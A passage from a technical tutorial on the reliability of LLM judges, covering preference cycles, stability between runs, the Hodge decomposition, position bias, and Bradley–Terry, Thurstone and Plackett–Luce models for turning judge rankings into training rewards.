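CIR also depends heavily on group size, because four responses form only 4 triples while eight form 56. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026), four judges compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When they judged coherence, only 0.8 to 4.1% of triples were circular, but 33 to 50% of documents had at least one cycle. Across all four criteria, the share of documents with a cycle reached 67%.

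The cycles were also concentrated in certain documents. On its worst document, Mistral-Small put 30.4% of the triples into cycles, more than the 25% expected from coin flips. Random errors can account for some of this clustering, since a single wrong verdict between the best and worst of eight summaries puts six triples into cycles. Still, a judge can be reliable on most prompts and useless on a few, and an average over all triples doesn't show this.

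The measured rate also depends heavily on the definition. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a non-transitivity rate of 67.96% for Qwen2.5-Max. This is the share of responses that belong to any cyclic cluster, in groups larger than four. The paper also treats a verdict that changes with the order of the responses as a tie that runs both ways. If A beats B, B beats C, and the verdict on A and C depends on the order, all three responses count as non-transitive. The figure is therefore not comparable with the 5 to 9% of groups reported in *Voting with the Graph*.

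A judge with a low CIR can still be inaccurate. Liu and colleagues gave one judge four different prompts, and the prompt that produced the fewest cycles was also the least accurate.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Groups of four with a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| P2 | 85.7% | 6.7% |
| P5 | 84.2% | 6.3% |
| P3 | 82.0% | 5.7% |
| P4 | 76.8% | 2.3% |

They attribute this to cautious prompts producing more ties, which leaves fewer decisive verdicts to form cycles. A judge that called every pair a tie would have a CIR of zero.

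### Stability between runs

Cycle counts describe one set of verdicts. To find out whether a second run would give the same order, we can use Kendall's tau. For two rankings of the same $K$ responses,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite orders}}{\binom{K}{2}}$$

Kendall's $\tau$ runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones, and averages 0 for unrelated rankings. ABC and BCA agree only on the order of B and C, so their $\tau$ is −1/3. Averaged over all 45 pairs of rankings, $\tau$ is 0.29 in Example 1 and 0.02 in Example 2, which is barely above the average for random rankings.

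A judge can do well on stability and badly on cycles, or the reverse. If it gave the same contradictory verdicts in every run, it would be stable but have many cycles. If it instead drew a random order before each run and followed it throughout, it would have no cycles, but its verdicts would match between runs only by chance.

In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of this contrast in practice. They had three small models decide which of two people should get priority, using three datasets of people seeking housing in St. Louis and one of emergency department patients. Llama-3-8B had the highest $\zeta$ on all four datasets. Qwen2.5-7B had the highest $\tau$ on all four, but the lowest $\zeta$ on three of them. The two measures would therefore have selected different judges on every dataset.

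The low $\zeta$ of the most stable model suggests that some of its contradictions recur. However, this $\tau$ doesn't isolate the judge's random error, because each run compared a different random 40% of the pairs, which also made the two final rankings differ. In the team's simulations with $\zeta$ fixed at 0.5, the agreement between runs rose from about 0.55 for 20 items to 0.79 for 100, because each item took part in more comparisons. Pokharel and colleagues therefore recommend collecting more comparisons when $\zeta$ is high and $\tau$ is low. They note that when $\zeta$ is low, more comparisons of the same kind won't make the judge consistent.

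They also argue that the judges' errors don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item a latent score and makes errors rarer as the gap between scores grows. Their version of the model spaces the scores equally, and the share of circular triples falls towards zero as the list gets longer. In the real data, that share stayed about constant. But they varied the length by drawing random subsets of the same cases. A random subset has the same expected share of circular triples as the full set, whatever causes the errors, so the constant share isn't evidence against latent scores.

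### What independent errors would look like

A *null model* predicts how many cycles random error alone would cause. Suppose the true order is ABC and each comparison comes out right with probability $p$, independently of the others. A cycle appears in two cases:

1. The judge gets A–B and B–C right and A–C wrong, with probability $p^2(1-p)$.
2. The judge gets A–B and B–C wrong and A–C right, with probability $p(1-p)^2$.

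Together these give

$$p^2(1-p) + p(1-p)^2 = p(1-p)$$

We can test this against the P2 results above, where the judge was right on 85.7% of comparisons and produced cycles in 6.7% of groups of four. With independent errors, each triple would be circular with probability 0.857 × 0.143 = 0.123. A group of four has four triples, so it would contain 0.49 circular triples on average. No group can contain more than two, so at least 0.49 / 2, or about 24%, of groups would have a cycle. About 8% of pairs tied. If the ties fell at random, 78% of triples would contain no ties, which lowers the minimum to 19%, still above the observed 6.7%.

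These figures are minimums. Under the model, the exact share of groups with cycles is $1 - (1-x)(1-2x)$, where $x = p(1-p)$. This gives 34% without ties and about 28% with them. The real judge produced cycles in only 6.7% of groups. Independent errors on 2 or 3% of comparisons would be enough to produce that many cycles, but the judge was wrong on 14%.

So most of the judge's errors are probably not independent flips. If a judge mistakenly puts a bad response at the top and ranks everything consistently with that, it makes an error without creating a cycle. Such errors may well recur on every repeat, and if they do, more calls would not remove them.

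The conclusion is only probable, because errors vary from pair to pair. Suppose the judge is right 57% of the time when it compares the best response with its closest rival, and always right otherwise. Its accuracy on the best response's three comparisons is then also 85.7%. Its errors are random, but they never cause a cycle, because swapping two neighbours gives another valid order. Differences between prompts matter less. If the judge picked at random in every pair in 29% of groups and was perfect in the rest, it would still produce cycles in about 18% of all groups, or 15% with ties.

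The accuracy figure is also incomplete. Each benchmark group has one chosen response and three rejected ones, and Liu and colleagues measured accuracy only on the three comparisons that include the chosen response. The calculation assumes the same accuracy for the three comparisons among rejected responses, which have no reference order. Rerunning the wrong comparisons would test more directly whether the errors are random, since random errors would often change and systematic ones would not.

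The gap matters when deciding how to treat cycles in training. Liu and colleagues' method removes comparisons that conflict with an overall order. They support it with simulations in which $p$ ranges from 0.70 to 0.90. They define $p$ as freedom from random error, which differs from accuracy. Even at $p = 0.90$, the simple model predicts cycles in 25% of groups of four, nearly four times the rate they observed in the real judge, so the simulated judges are much noisier.

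### Separating scores from cycles

Cycle counts use only the winner of each pair and ignore the margin. Jiang and colleagues developed a method that uses both. Let $Y_{ij} = (n_{ij} - n_{ji})/N$ be the margin by which response $i$ beats response $j$, from −1 to 1. The method, called HodgeRank, finds the scores $s_i$ whose differences come closest to the margins:

$$\min_s \sum_{i<j} \left(Y_{ij} - (s_i - s_j)\right)^2$$

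When the judge compares every pair equally often, the solution is $s_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_j Y_{ij}$, a response's total margin divided by $K$. These scores rank the responses in the same order as the Borda count. The *Hodge decomposition* splits the data into the fitted differences, called the *score part*, and the remainder, called the *cyclic part*. The two parts are orthogonal, so their sums of squares add up to the total, and we can calculate what share of it is cyclic.

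| | A over B | B over C | C over A | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Example 1: margins** | 0.20 | 1.00 | −0.20 | 1.08 |
| Score part | −0.13 | 0.67 | −0.53 | 0.75 |
| Cyclic part | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| **Example 2: margins** | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Score part | 0.07 | 0.07 | −0.13 | 0.03 |
| Cyclic part | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The cyclic share is 0.33 / 1.08 = 31% in Example 1 and 0.33 / 0.36 = 93% in Example 2. The scores in Example 2 explain almost nothing, so an order based on them would be close to arbitrary.

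Example 1 has no majority cycle, but nearly a third of it is cyclic, which is why Borda and Condorcet disagree about it. The scores put B above A by 0.13, but the cyclic part adds 0.33 in A's favour, giving A a majority margin of 0.20. Without the cyclic part, the margins would equal the score differences and both rules would give the same order.

The cyclic share should be compared with a baseline, because even a single ranking has a nonzero cyclic share. The ranking ABC puts A above B by 1 and B above C by 1, so consistent scores would put A above C by 2, but a margin can't exceed 1. This mismatch gives any single ranking of three responses a cyclic share of 11%. If a judge tosses a coin for every pair, the expected cyclic part is $(K-2)/K$ of the expected total, which is a third for three responses and seven-eighths for sixteen. A high share in a large group with small margins may therefore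 be only noise.

The cyclic part is the same size in both examples because all ten rankings in each are rotations of ABC, and every rotation adds a cyclic flow in the same direction. The mirror-image orders ACB, BAC and CBA would cancel it. If a judge ranked at random, all ten rankings would come from just one of these two groups about once in 500 sets of ten. Small slips from a true order ABC wouldn't produce this pattern either, because the most common slips should be swaps of neighbours, BAC and ACB, and neither appears. If Example 1 came from a real judge, its four BCA rankings would look more like a second way of judging A, or an effect of the order in which the prompt lists the items, than like mistakes.

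When the judge skips some pairs, cycles can also run through four or more responses without forming a triangle. If A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, and the judge makes no other comparisons, there is no triple to count. In the decomposition, triangular cycles are *curl* and these longer ones are *harmonic*. Jiang and colleagues explain that a large harmonic part casts doubt on the whole ranking. If nearly all the inconsistency is curl, the order of close neighbours is unreliable, but the order of responses far apart in the ranking may be fine.

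A later extension separates out position bias too. In *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (2017), $y_{ij}$ is the verdict in favour of $i$ when comparing $i$ with $j$, and $y_{ji}$ is the verdict in favour of $j$ when comparing $j$ with $i$. The average

$$b_{ij} = \frac{y_{ij} + y_{ji}}{2}$$

captures the position bias for that pair. If the first response wins in both orders, both verdicts are +1 and $b_{ij} = 1$, so the result is all bias. If the same response wins both times, the verdicts are +1 and −1 and $b_{ij} = 0$. What remains after subtracting $b_{ij}$ splits into scores and cycles as before.

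### What swapping and splitting remove

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested how cycles depend on the quality gap between responses. They compared answers from sets of three models to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended requests. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, 3.98% of instructions gave non-transitive results when the three models differed clearly in quality, and 8.45% when they were similar. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21 to 23% whatever the gap.

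Most of these cases involved near-ties. Xu and colleagues treated a preference between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, and they counted a result as non-transitive if, for example, A beat B but C tied with both. Without the tie rule, GPT-4-Turbo's rates fell to 0.25% and 2.86%, which still shows the effect of close pairs. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate fell below 2%. In the closest comparison, it had fewer non-transitive results than GPT-4-Turbo, the stronger judge. The paper suggests that other fixed biases may have given it a consistent order.

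Averaging the judge's preference over both orders of the answers cut GPT-4-Turbo's non-transitive cases by 17 to 44% compared with using a random order each time. The reduction was smallest for the three similar models. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, averaging slightly increased the number of non-transitive cases. Its preferences depended so much on position that those from the two orders often cancelled out, leaving a near-tie.

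Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias isn't the only cause of violations, because some remain even when swapping the order of the answers changes none of the verdicts. The evidence is thin. With their standard prompt and three similar models, they found one violation among the 217 instructions where all three verdicts were stable, and 67 among the rest. So nearly all the violations involved at least one pair where the order mattered. That is consistent with position bias, but random error, which is most common on close pairs, could also explain it.

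Asking the judge for reasoning raised the number of fully stable instructions from 217 to 301, but it also raised violations from 68 to 153. A checklist without reasoning reduced violations only slightly, from 68 to 64. Following the standard advice to let a judge think first may therefore reduce position bias but increase cycles.

A checklist can reduce cycles more if the judge assesses each item separately. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Back to Blackwell* on 100 prompts, each with its own checklist. The judge either read the whole checklist and gave a single verdict, or compared the responses on one item at a time. They showed it every pair in both orders and averaged five queries. Judging items separately reduced the share of cases with a cycle and the share in which no response beat all the others, but both still occurred and became more common as the number of responses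 grew.

The reduction suggests that some cycles come from combining criteria. The cause of the rest is less clear. Averaging five queries leaves some random error, especially when two responses are about equal on an item. A single item may also combine several considerations. Zhang and colleagues treat the remaining cycles as real enough to need a training method that doesn't assume a best response.

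### Error or preference?

A cycle may therefore be an error by a judge whose preferences have a true order, or an accurate record of preferences that have no such order. Liu and colleagues assume that cycles are errors, but accept that their method can discard valid preferences when they are not. A few checks can help tell the two cases apart.

The check that takes the fewest calls is to repeat the weakest comparison in the cycle. If a true order exists and the only problem is random error, at least one majority in the cycle contradicts that order by chance. In Example 2, the weakest is C's 6–4 win over A. Ten tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly 75% of the time, so this win is very weak evidence of a real cycle. A 60–40 split after a hundred calls would be about two standard errors from even and much harder to dismiss as chance.

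Those extra calls should use shuffled orders, with the order recorded each time. If C beats A mainly when C comes first, the cycle is at least partly an artefact of the prompt. If the cycle persists in both orders, the judge can be asked to rank A, B and C separately on each criterion. Stable but different rankings, such as ABC for accuracy and BCA for clarity, would suggest that the criteria really conflict. Cycles within a single narrow criterion are more likely to be noise.

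A second judge can also help, but only if we compare the direction of the cycles. Gupta and Kumar found that different judges tend to be uncertain about the same documents, so two judges may both produce cycles on a group because its responses are hard to tell apart. If both prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, their agreement is better evidence of a real pattern, although they could share a bias. Liu and colleagues also suggest looking for patterns across prompts. If accurate but dull responses keep beating lively but careless ones, and the same kinds of response keep forming the same cycle, random error is an unlikely explanation.

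## Fitting a score to each response

Suppose the checks point to random error, meaning that the judge's rankings vary around a stable assessment of each response. We can then give each response a latent score $s_i$ and use a statistical model to turn the scores into a probability for every possible verdict. We fit the model by finding the scores that make the judge's actual verdicts most likely.

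### A score plus noise

The main models all start from one idea. On each call, the judge forms an impression of every response,

$$x_i = s_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

and orders the responses by these impressions. The noise $\varepsilon_i$ takes a new random value for each response on each call. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed this account of human judgment in 1927. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, show how the choice of noise distribution leads to different models.

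Thurstone used normal noise. If its standard deviation is $\tau$ for every response, then

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s_i - s_j}{\sqrt{2}\,\tau}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. This is the Thurstone model, also called Thurstone–Mosteller.

If the noise instead follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer upper tail, the difference between two impressions has a logistic distribution and the formula becomes simpler:

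$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(s_i - s_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}} = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + e^{s_j}}$$

The Bradley–Terry model gives each response a score. The difference between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that the higher-scoring response wins, so a gap of 1.1 means odds of about 3 to 1, or a 75% chance of winning. Bradley and Terry published the model in 1952, though Ernst Zermelo had already used it for chess in 1928.

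Each distribution has a psychological argument behind it. The noise in an impression will be close to normal if the impression is the average of many small stimuli, and often close to Gumbel if it is the strongest of many stimuli. A judge that weighs a whole essay may therefore be closer to Thurstone's model, and one that reacts to the most striking passage closer to Bradley–Terry. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually fit very similarly in practice.

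For pairwise data, both models have the same form of likelihood. If $F$ is the normal or logistic curve, with the noise scale set to one unit, then

$$L(s) = \prod_{i<j} F(s_i - s_j)^{n_{ij}} \, F(s_j - s_i)^{n_{ji}}.$$

Multiplying the terms assumes that each comparison is independent of the others once we know the scores. A systematic bias breaks this assumption and skews the scores.

Both models also rule out cycles in the true probabilities, so they treat any observed cycle as chance. Bradley–Terry makes a precise prediction about such cycles, which Hamilton and colleagues call the product rule. For separate comparisons of three responses, a cycle in one direction must be exactly as likely as a cycle in the other:

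$$p_{AB}\,p_{BC}\,p_{CA} = p_{AC}\,p_{CB}\,p_{BA}$$

In Example 2, the left side is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.294 and the right side is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.036. Example 1 has no majority cycle, but it fails too, with 0.24 on the left and zero on the right.

### From pairs to whole rankings

The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. If we add independent Gumbel noise to each score and sort the results, the probability of the ranking $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_K$ is

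$$P(r_1 \succ r_2 \succ \dots \succ r_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{s_{r_k}}}{\sum_{m=k}^{K} e^{s_{r_m}}}.$$

This is the same as choosing the best response from the whole group, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For the ranking ABC, the first factor is the chance of choosing A from all three, and the second is the chance of choosing B from B and C. With $N$ independent rankings, the likelihood is the product of their probabilities. Normal noise gives no formula this simple for a long ranking, which is one reason Plackett–Luce is popular.

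The simplicity depends on a further assumption, independence of irrelevant alternatives. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) defines it as the condition that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing any two items stays the same whatever else is in the set.

Groups sampled from a single model can easily violate this assumption. Suppose A and B are equally good, and the group also contains A′, a near copy of A. Plackett–Luce gives all three a one-third chance of first place. But a judge that treats A and A′ as the same answer may still rank B first half the time, and A and A′ first a quarter of the time each. Adding A′ would then lower the odds of ranking A first rather than B from 1:1 to 1:2, even though A′ is irrelevant to that comparison.

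### How the shape of the noise sets the reward gaps

The choice between normal and logistic noise seldom changes the order of the responses, but it affects the gaps between their scores. The table shows the score gap for several win probabilities, as a multiple of the gap for 75%. In the last column, the gap is proportional to the margin over 50%, as it is for win rates and HodgeRank.

| Chance of winning | Logistic noise | Normal noise | Straight line |
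|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 75% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 99% | 4.2 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 99.9% | 6.3 | 4.6 | 2.0 |

The choice of curve hardly matters when the win probability is below 90%. At 99%, the score gap is 4.2 times the gap at 75% under logistic noise and 3.4 times under normal noise. Going from 99% to 99.9% increases the logistic gap by another half but barely changes the straight-line one. Ten rankings are too few to distinguish 99% from 99.9%, so at the extremes the assumed curve determines the reward much more than the data do.

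We could instead learn the curve that converts score gaps into win probabilities. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) requires only that the chance of winning never falls as the score gap grows. The fitted curve can have flat stretches, where different scores give the same probability, so the paper recommends ranking items by the sum of their fitted win probabilities (a Borda count) instead of by their scores. A single group with ten repeats has too few comparisons to fit the curve reliably, so a training team would probably have to pool data from many prompts.

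### Why Bradley–Terry and win rate give the same order

Suppose the judge compares every pair $N$ times. To find the best Bradley–Terry scores, we differentiate the log-likelihood with respect to each $s_i$ and set the result to zero. This gives

$$\sum_{j \ne i} n_{ij} = N \sum_{j \ne i} \sigma(s_i - s_j).$$

The left side is the number of comparisons that response $i$ won, and the right side is the number it should win according to the fitted scores.

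Suppose two responses have scores $s_i > s_k$. Because $\sigma$ is an increasing function, $i$ has a better chance than $k$ of beating any third response. In their own match, $i$ has more than a 50% chance of winning. So the right side is larger for $i$ than for $k$, and the left side must be larger too. The response with the higher score therefore always has more wins and a higher win rate.

The argument does not require the Bradley–Terry model to be true. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves the result for data from people with conflicting preferences, where no single set of scores explains the choices. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) restates it for leaderboards of AI models and warns that it may fail if some pairs are compared more often than others.

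Hamilton and colleagues explain that, of the many sets of pairwise probabilities that would reproduce each response's observed number of wins, the Bradley–Terry set has maximum entropy. This is another argument for Bradley–Terry, because it roughly means that the model adds the fewest assumptions beyond the win totals.

But because the Bradley–Terry fit uses only the totals, it ignores exactly the part of the data that the Hodge decomposition separates out as cyclic. If the data include one win each for A over B, B over C and C over A, reversing all three leaves every response with the same number of wins, so the scores don't change.

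### Example 1 under four models

The six ABC and four BCA rankings give A 12 wins, B 14 and C 4, which are also their Borda totals. Only score differences matter, so we can set C's score to 0 in each fitted model.

| Model | A | B | C | Fitted chance that A beats B | Advantages of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda total | 12 | 14 | 4 | – | +0.46, +0.93, −1.39 |
| Thurstone | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0 | 41% | +0.43, +0.95, −1.38 |
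| Bradley–Terry | 1.24 | 1.55 | 0 | 42% | +0.47, +0.92, −1.39 |
| Plackett–Luce | 0.80 | 1.29 | 0 | 38% | +0.19, +1.12, −1.31 |

(The Thurstone scores use the standard deviation of the difference between two impressions as their unit.)

All four put B first. Bradley–Terry gives A only a 42% chance of beating B, although A won six of their ten comparisons. This is because B beat C every time, while A beat C only 6 to 4. In a model with one score per response, these results count as evidence that B is stronger than A, and they outweigh A's narrow lead over B in direct comparisons.

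A standard way to compute the scores is the minorization–maximization algorithm. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) used it to rank research proposals from a language model's pairwise choices. It works with the strengths $\pi_i = e^{s_i}$. We start with equal strengths and repeatedly replace them with

$$\pi_i \leftarrow \frac{\text{wins of } i}{\sum_{j \neq i} N_{ij} / (\pi_i + \pi_j)},$$

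where $N_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between $i$ and $j$, and rescale the strengths to add up to 1. In Example 1, the first step gives 0.40, 0.47 and 0.13, which are simply the shares of all 30 wins. Later steps adjust for the strength of the opponents, and the values settle at 0.38, 0.51 and 0.11.

The Bradley–Terry fit to Example 1 comes very close to describing a judge without the cyclic pattern. It gives A a 42% chance of beating B and a 78% chance of beating C, and gives B an 82% chance of beating C. If we remove the cyclic part of the example and turn the remaining margins back into win shares, we get 43%, 77% and 83%. When used as rewards, the Bradley–Terry scores produce almost the same advantages as plain win rates.

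Plackett–Luce favours B more strongly because it treats the top and bottom of a ranking asymmetrically. In an ABC ranking, the judge picks A once, at the first step. In a BCA ranking, the judge passes over A twice, first for B and then for C. Bradley–Terry counts these rankings as two wins and two losses for A.

Because of this asymmetry, Plackett–Luce can rank responses in a different order from their win rates. Suppose the judge returns ABC 17 times and BCA 8 times. A wins the Borda count by 34 to 33, and Bradley–Terry also puts A first, but Plackett–Luce puts B first, with a log-score of about 1.38 against A's 1.31.

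Plackett–Luce also fits Example 1 poorly. Under the fitted scores, BAC is the most likely ranking, with a probability of 37%, but the judge never returned it in ten rankings. If the model were correct, that would happen only about 1% of the time. Comparing predicted and observed ranking frequencies requires no more judge calls, and here it clearly suggests that the scores don't explain the judge's behaviour.

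### What a wrong model recovers

An optimizer will return Bradley–Terry scores even for data that the model can't explain. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what those scores mean. Let $p_{ij}$ be the judge's true probability of preferring $i$ to $j$, and let $q_{ij}$ be the share of all comparisons that involve this pair. With unlimited data, fitting Bradley–Terry minimizes

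$$\sum_{i<j} q_{ij} \, D\big(p_{ij} \,\|\, \sigma(s_i - s_j)\big),$$

$$D(p \,\|\, \hat p) = p \log\frac{p}{\hat p} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-\hat p}.$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the fitted probability $\hat p$ is from the true one. The fit therefore finds the Bradley–Terry distribution closest to the judge's preferences, with more weight on pairs that have more comparisons.

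If the model is true, every divergence can reach zero at once, so the weights $q_{ij}$ don't affect the scores in the long run. If it is false, reducing the error on one pair increases it on another, so the choice of which pairs to compare changes the scores even if the judge's preferences stay the same.

We can see this by keeping the win shares from Example 1 and changing only the number of calls for each pair.

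| Calls for A–B, A–C, B–C | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Fitted chance that A beats B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 1.24 | 1.55 | 0 | 42% |
| 20, 10, 10 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 | 50% |
| 40, 10, 10 | 1.48 | 1.30 | 0 | 55% |
| 50, 50, 10 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0 | 53% |

Doubling the calls for A against B turns B's lead into a tie, and any further increase puts A first. The variance rule of Saha and colleagues would produce an allocation like the one in the last row. If we then fit Bradley–Terry to all the calls together, this rule, which is meant to reduce random error, can also change which response gets the highest reward.

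The win rate doesn't have this problem if we first calculate the share for each pair and then average the shares. It stays at 0.60 for A and 0.70 for B in every row. We can also weight the Bradley–Terry likelihood so that each pair counts equally. Both remedies need some comparisons of every pair, which a knockout or a fixed anchor doesn't provide.

Pukdee and colleagues also ran a simulation with 16 items. They started with preferences that fit Bradley–Terry exactly, then changed them so that no scores could reproduce them but the closest Bradley–Terry distribution stayed the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the fitted scores were close to the same target in both cases. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell to 2.8 percentage points for the original preferences, but only to 6.6 for the changed ones. More data therefore made the scores more stable, but the scores still didn't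 describe the changed preferences accurately.

The basic models assume the same amount of noise for every response, so they can also go wrong when the judge's impression of one response varies widely between calls. Suppose the judge's impressions of A, B and C are 10, 5 and 4 in six calls, and 3, 5 and 4 in the other four. These impressions produce exactly the rankings in Example 1. A has the highest average, at 7.2, but Bradley–Terry puts B first because the rankings don't record how large A's lead was.

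Siththaranjan and colleagues describe this as a general effect of *hidden context*, meaning anything that influences the choice but is missing from the model's input. In their example, a company trains a college admissions assistant on user feedback. Most users come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about a grant for low-income students. The assistant learns to leave the information out, which benefits the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who need it. For a judge, the hidden context might be which criterion dominates its reasoning on a particular call. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a distribution of scores for each response, so that a wide spread can reveal the conflict. This helps detect the problem, but rankings alone still don't show how strongly the judge prefers one response to another.

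### When the fit is worth the trouble

If every pair has the same number of comparisons, Bradley–Terry adds little to the win rate. It gives the same order, with larger gaps at the extremes. It is more useful when responses face different opponents, as in a tournament, because it accounts for how strong those opponents are. It can score a response that wins two of three matches against strong opponents higher than one that wins two of three against weak ones, even though their win totals are equal.

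Pukdee and colleagues show that the error in the fitted scores is larger when the comparisons link the responses weakly. For a fixed list of items, their measure of link strength reduces to the algebraic connectivity of the comparison graph, a standard quantity from graph theory. With eight responses, comparing a fixed anchor once with each of the other seven gives a connectivity of 1, and comparing every pair once gives 8. Comparing every pair takes four times as many comparisons, so it provides twice as much connectivity per comparison.

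*Rank Centrality* (2012) describes another way to account for opponents, using a random walk among the responses. The walk moves from response $i$ to response $j$ with a probability proportional to how often $j$ beat $i$, and otherwise stays at $i$. A response's score is the long-run share of time the walk spends on it. A response therefore scores well if it beats many others, or if it beats others with high scores.

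*Top-K Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2016) explains that these shares match the strengths $\pi_i$ if Bradley–Terry holds and the number of comparisons is unlimited. Otherwise, they can differ. In Example 1, the shares are 0.43 for A, 0.46 for B and 0.11 for C. B's lead is smaller than under Bradley–Terry because A gets extra credit for beating B, a strong opponent. If A beat B 65% of the time instead of 60%, Rank Centrality would put A first, although B would still have the higher win rate.

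These alternatives have not yet shown a clear advantage in training. In GRPO runs by Liu and colleagues, training on win rates gave a score of 51.6 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, compared with 51.5 for Plackett–Luce scores and 49.9 for Rank Centrality.

### A response that always wins

If A beats every other response in every comparison, the best estimate of its Bradley–Terry score is infinite, because raising the score always makes the data slightly more likely. *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (2023) gives the general condition for finite scores: however we divide the responses into two sets, each set must contain a response that has beaten one in the other. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* describes the same problem in terms of fitted probabilities that reach 0 or 1.

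Example 1 meets the condition, even though B beat C in all ten rankings, because A beat B at least once and C beat A at least once. Many real groups won't meet it, because a fairly reliable judge will often put the same response first in all ten rankings. Infinite scores are therefore common in training, and more common with better judges.

The usual cure is a *prior*, a term that makes extreme scores less plausible before we look at the data. Vojnovic, Yun and Zhou (2019), in *Accelerated MM Algorithms for Ranking Scores Inference from Comparison Data*, use a gamma distribution for each strength $\pi_i$, which ensures that an estimate exists for any set of results. The distribution has a shape parameter $\alpha$. With only two responses, the effect on the score gap is the same as adding $\alpha - 1$ imaginary wins to each side. If A beats B ten times out of ten, the gap becomes

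$$s_A - s_B = \log \frac{10 + (\alpha - 1)}{\alpha - 1}.$$

With one imaginary win each, the log-score gap is 2.4. With half a win it is 3.0, and with a tenth of a win it is 4.6. At $\alpha = 1$ the gap is still infinite. The ten real comparisons are the same in each case, so the prior determines how much better A appears to be.

A score that keeps growing affects the rest of the group too, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In a group of three, as A's score grows, the advantages approach +1.41 for A and −0.71 for each of the others, so any difference between B and C disappears from the training signal. Win rates avoid this without a prior because they can't go above 1. If A always wins and B beats C 6 to 4, the win rates are 1.0, 0.3 and 0.2, and the advantages are +1.40, −0.56 and −0.84.

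A prior that treats all responses alike doesn't change their order when every pair has the same number of comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for a penalty on the squared scores, and the same reasoning applies to the gamma prior. A team can therefore choose the strength of the prior for its effect on the gaps between scores, and should use the same value for every group. With a very weak prior, the standard algorithm can become extremely slow. Vojnovic and colleagues fix this by rescaling the responses' strengths at each step, although for a group of 8 or 16 responses, fitting the scores takes little compute compared with running the judge.

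### Splitting rankings into pairs

With full rankings, we can fit Plackett–Luce directly or split each ranking into pairs and fit Bradley–Terry. The second approach has been common in training from human feedback. For example, OpenAI used all the pairs from each ranking to learn the rewards for InstructGPT, an early model trained this way.

However, the pairs from one ranking are not independent. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) obtains independent pairs under Plackett–Luce by using each item in only one pair per ranking. For 16 responses, that leaves only 8 of the 120 pairs.

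Using all the pairs is still reasonable for estimating scores. Removing a response from a Plackett–Luce ranking leaves a Plackett–Luce ranking of the others, so each pair, taken alone, follows Bradley–Terry. The fitted scores make each response's expected rank equal its average observed rank. If Plackett–Luce is true, the split-pair estimates therefore converge to the correct scores even though they ignore the dependence between pairs, as Han and Xu (2023) show in *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett-Luce model*.

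Treating the pairs from a ranking as independent comparisons makes the scores look more certain than they are. If all $K$ responses are equally good, the variance of a response's total wins is $(K+1)/3$ times what independent comparisons would give. The usual standard errors are therefore too small by a factor of 1.7 for 8 responses and 2.4 for 16. A simple remedy is to resample whole rankings instead of pairs and repeat the fit each time. When we draw ten rankings at random, with replacement, from the ten in Example 1, B finishes ahead of A in 62% of the samples, so the order of the top two responses is very uncertain even with 30 pairwise results.

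Splitting a ranking into pairs can go wrong when the judge gives only part of the ranking. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016) explains that extracting every known pair from partial rankings and weighting them equally can leave an error that no amount of data removes. For example, suppose the judge selects the best two of four responses, where A has strength 3 and the others have strength 1, so A should beat B with odds of 3 to 1. Under Plackett–Luce, A makes the top two without B four times as often as B does without A. If we treat each selected response as having beaten each rejected one, the fitted odds approach 4 to 1 as we collect more selections.

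For full rankings, the Plackett–Luce likelihood has stronger theoretical support than splitting each ranking into pairs. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove that both approaches converge when the model is true, but that the full likelihood uses a large dataset more efficiently. Han and Xu find the same advantage but note that calculating exact standard errors for the full likelihood means going through every possible ordering, which they consider impractical even for races with 14 horses.

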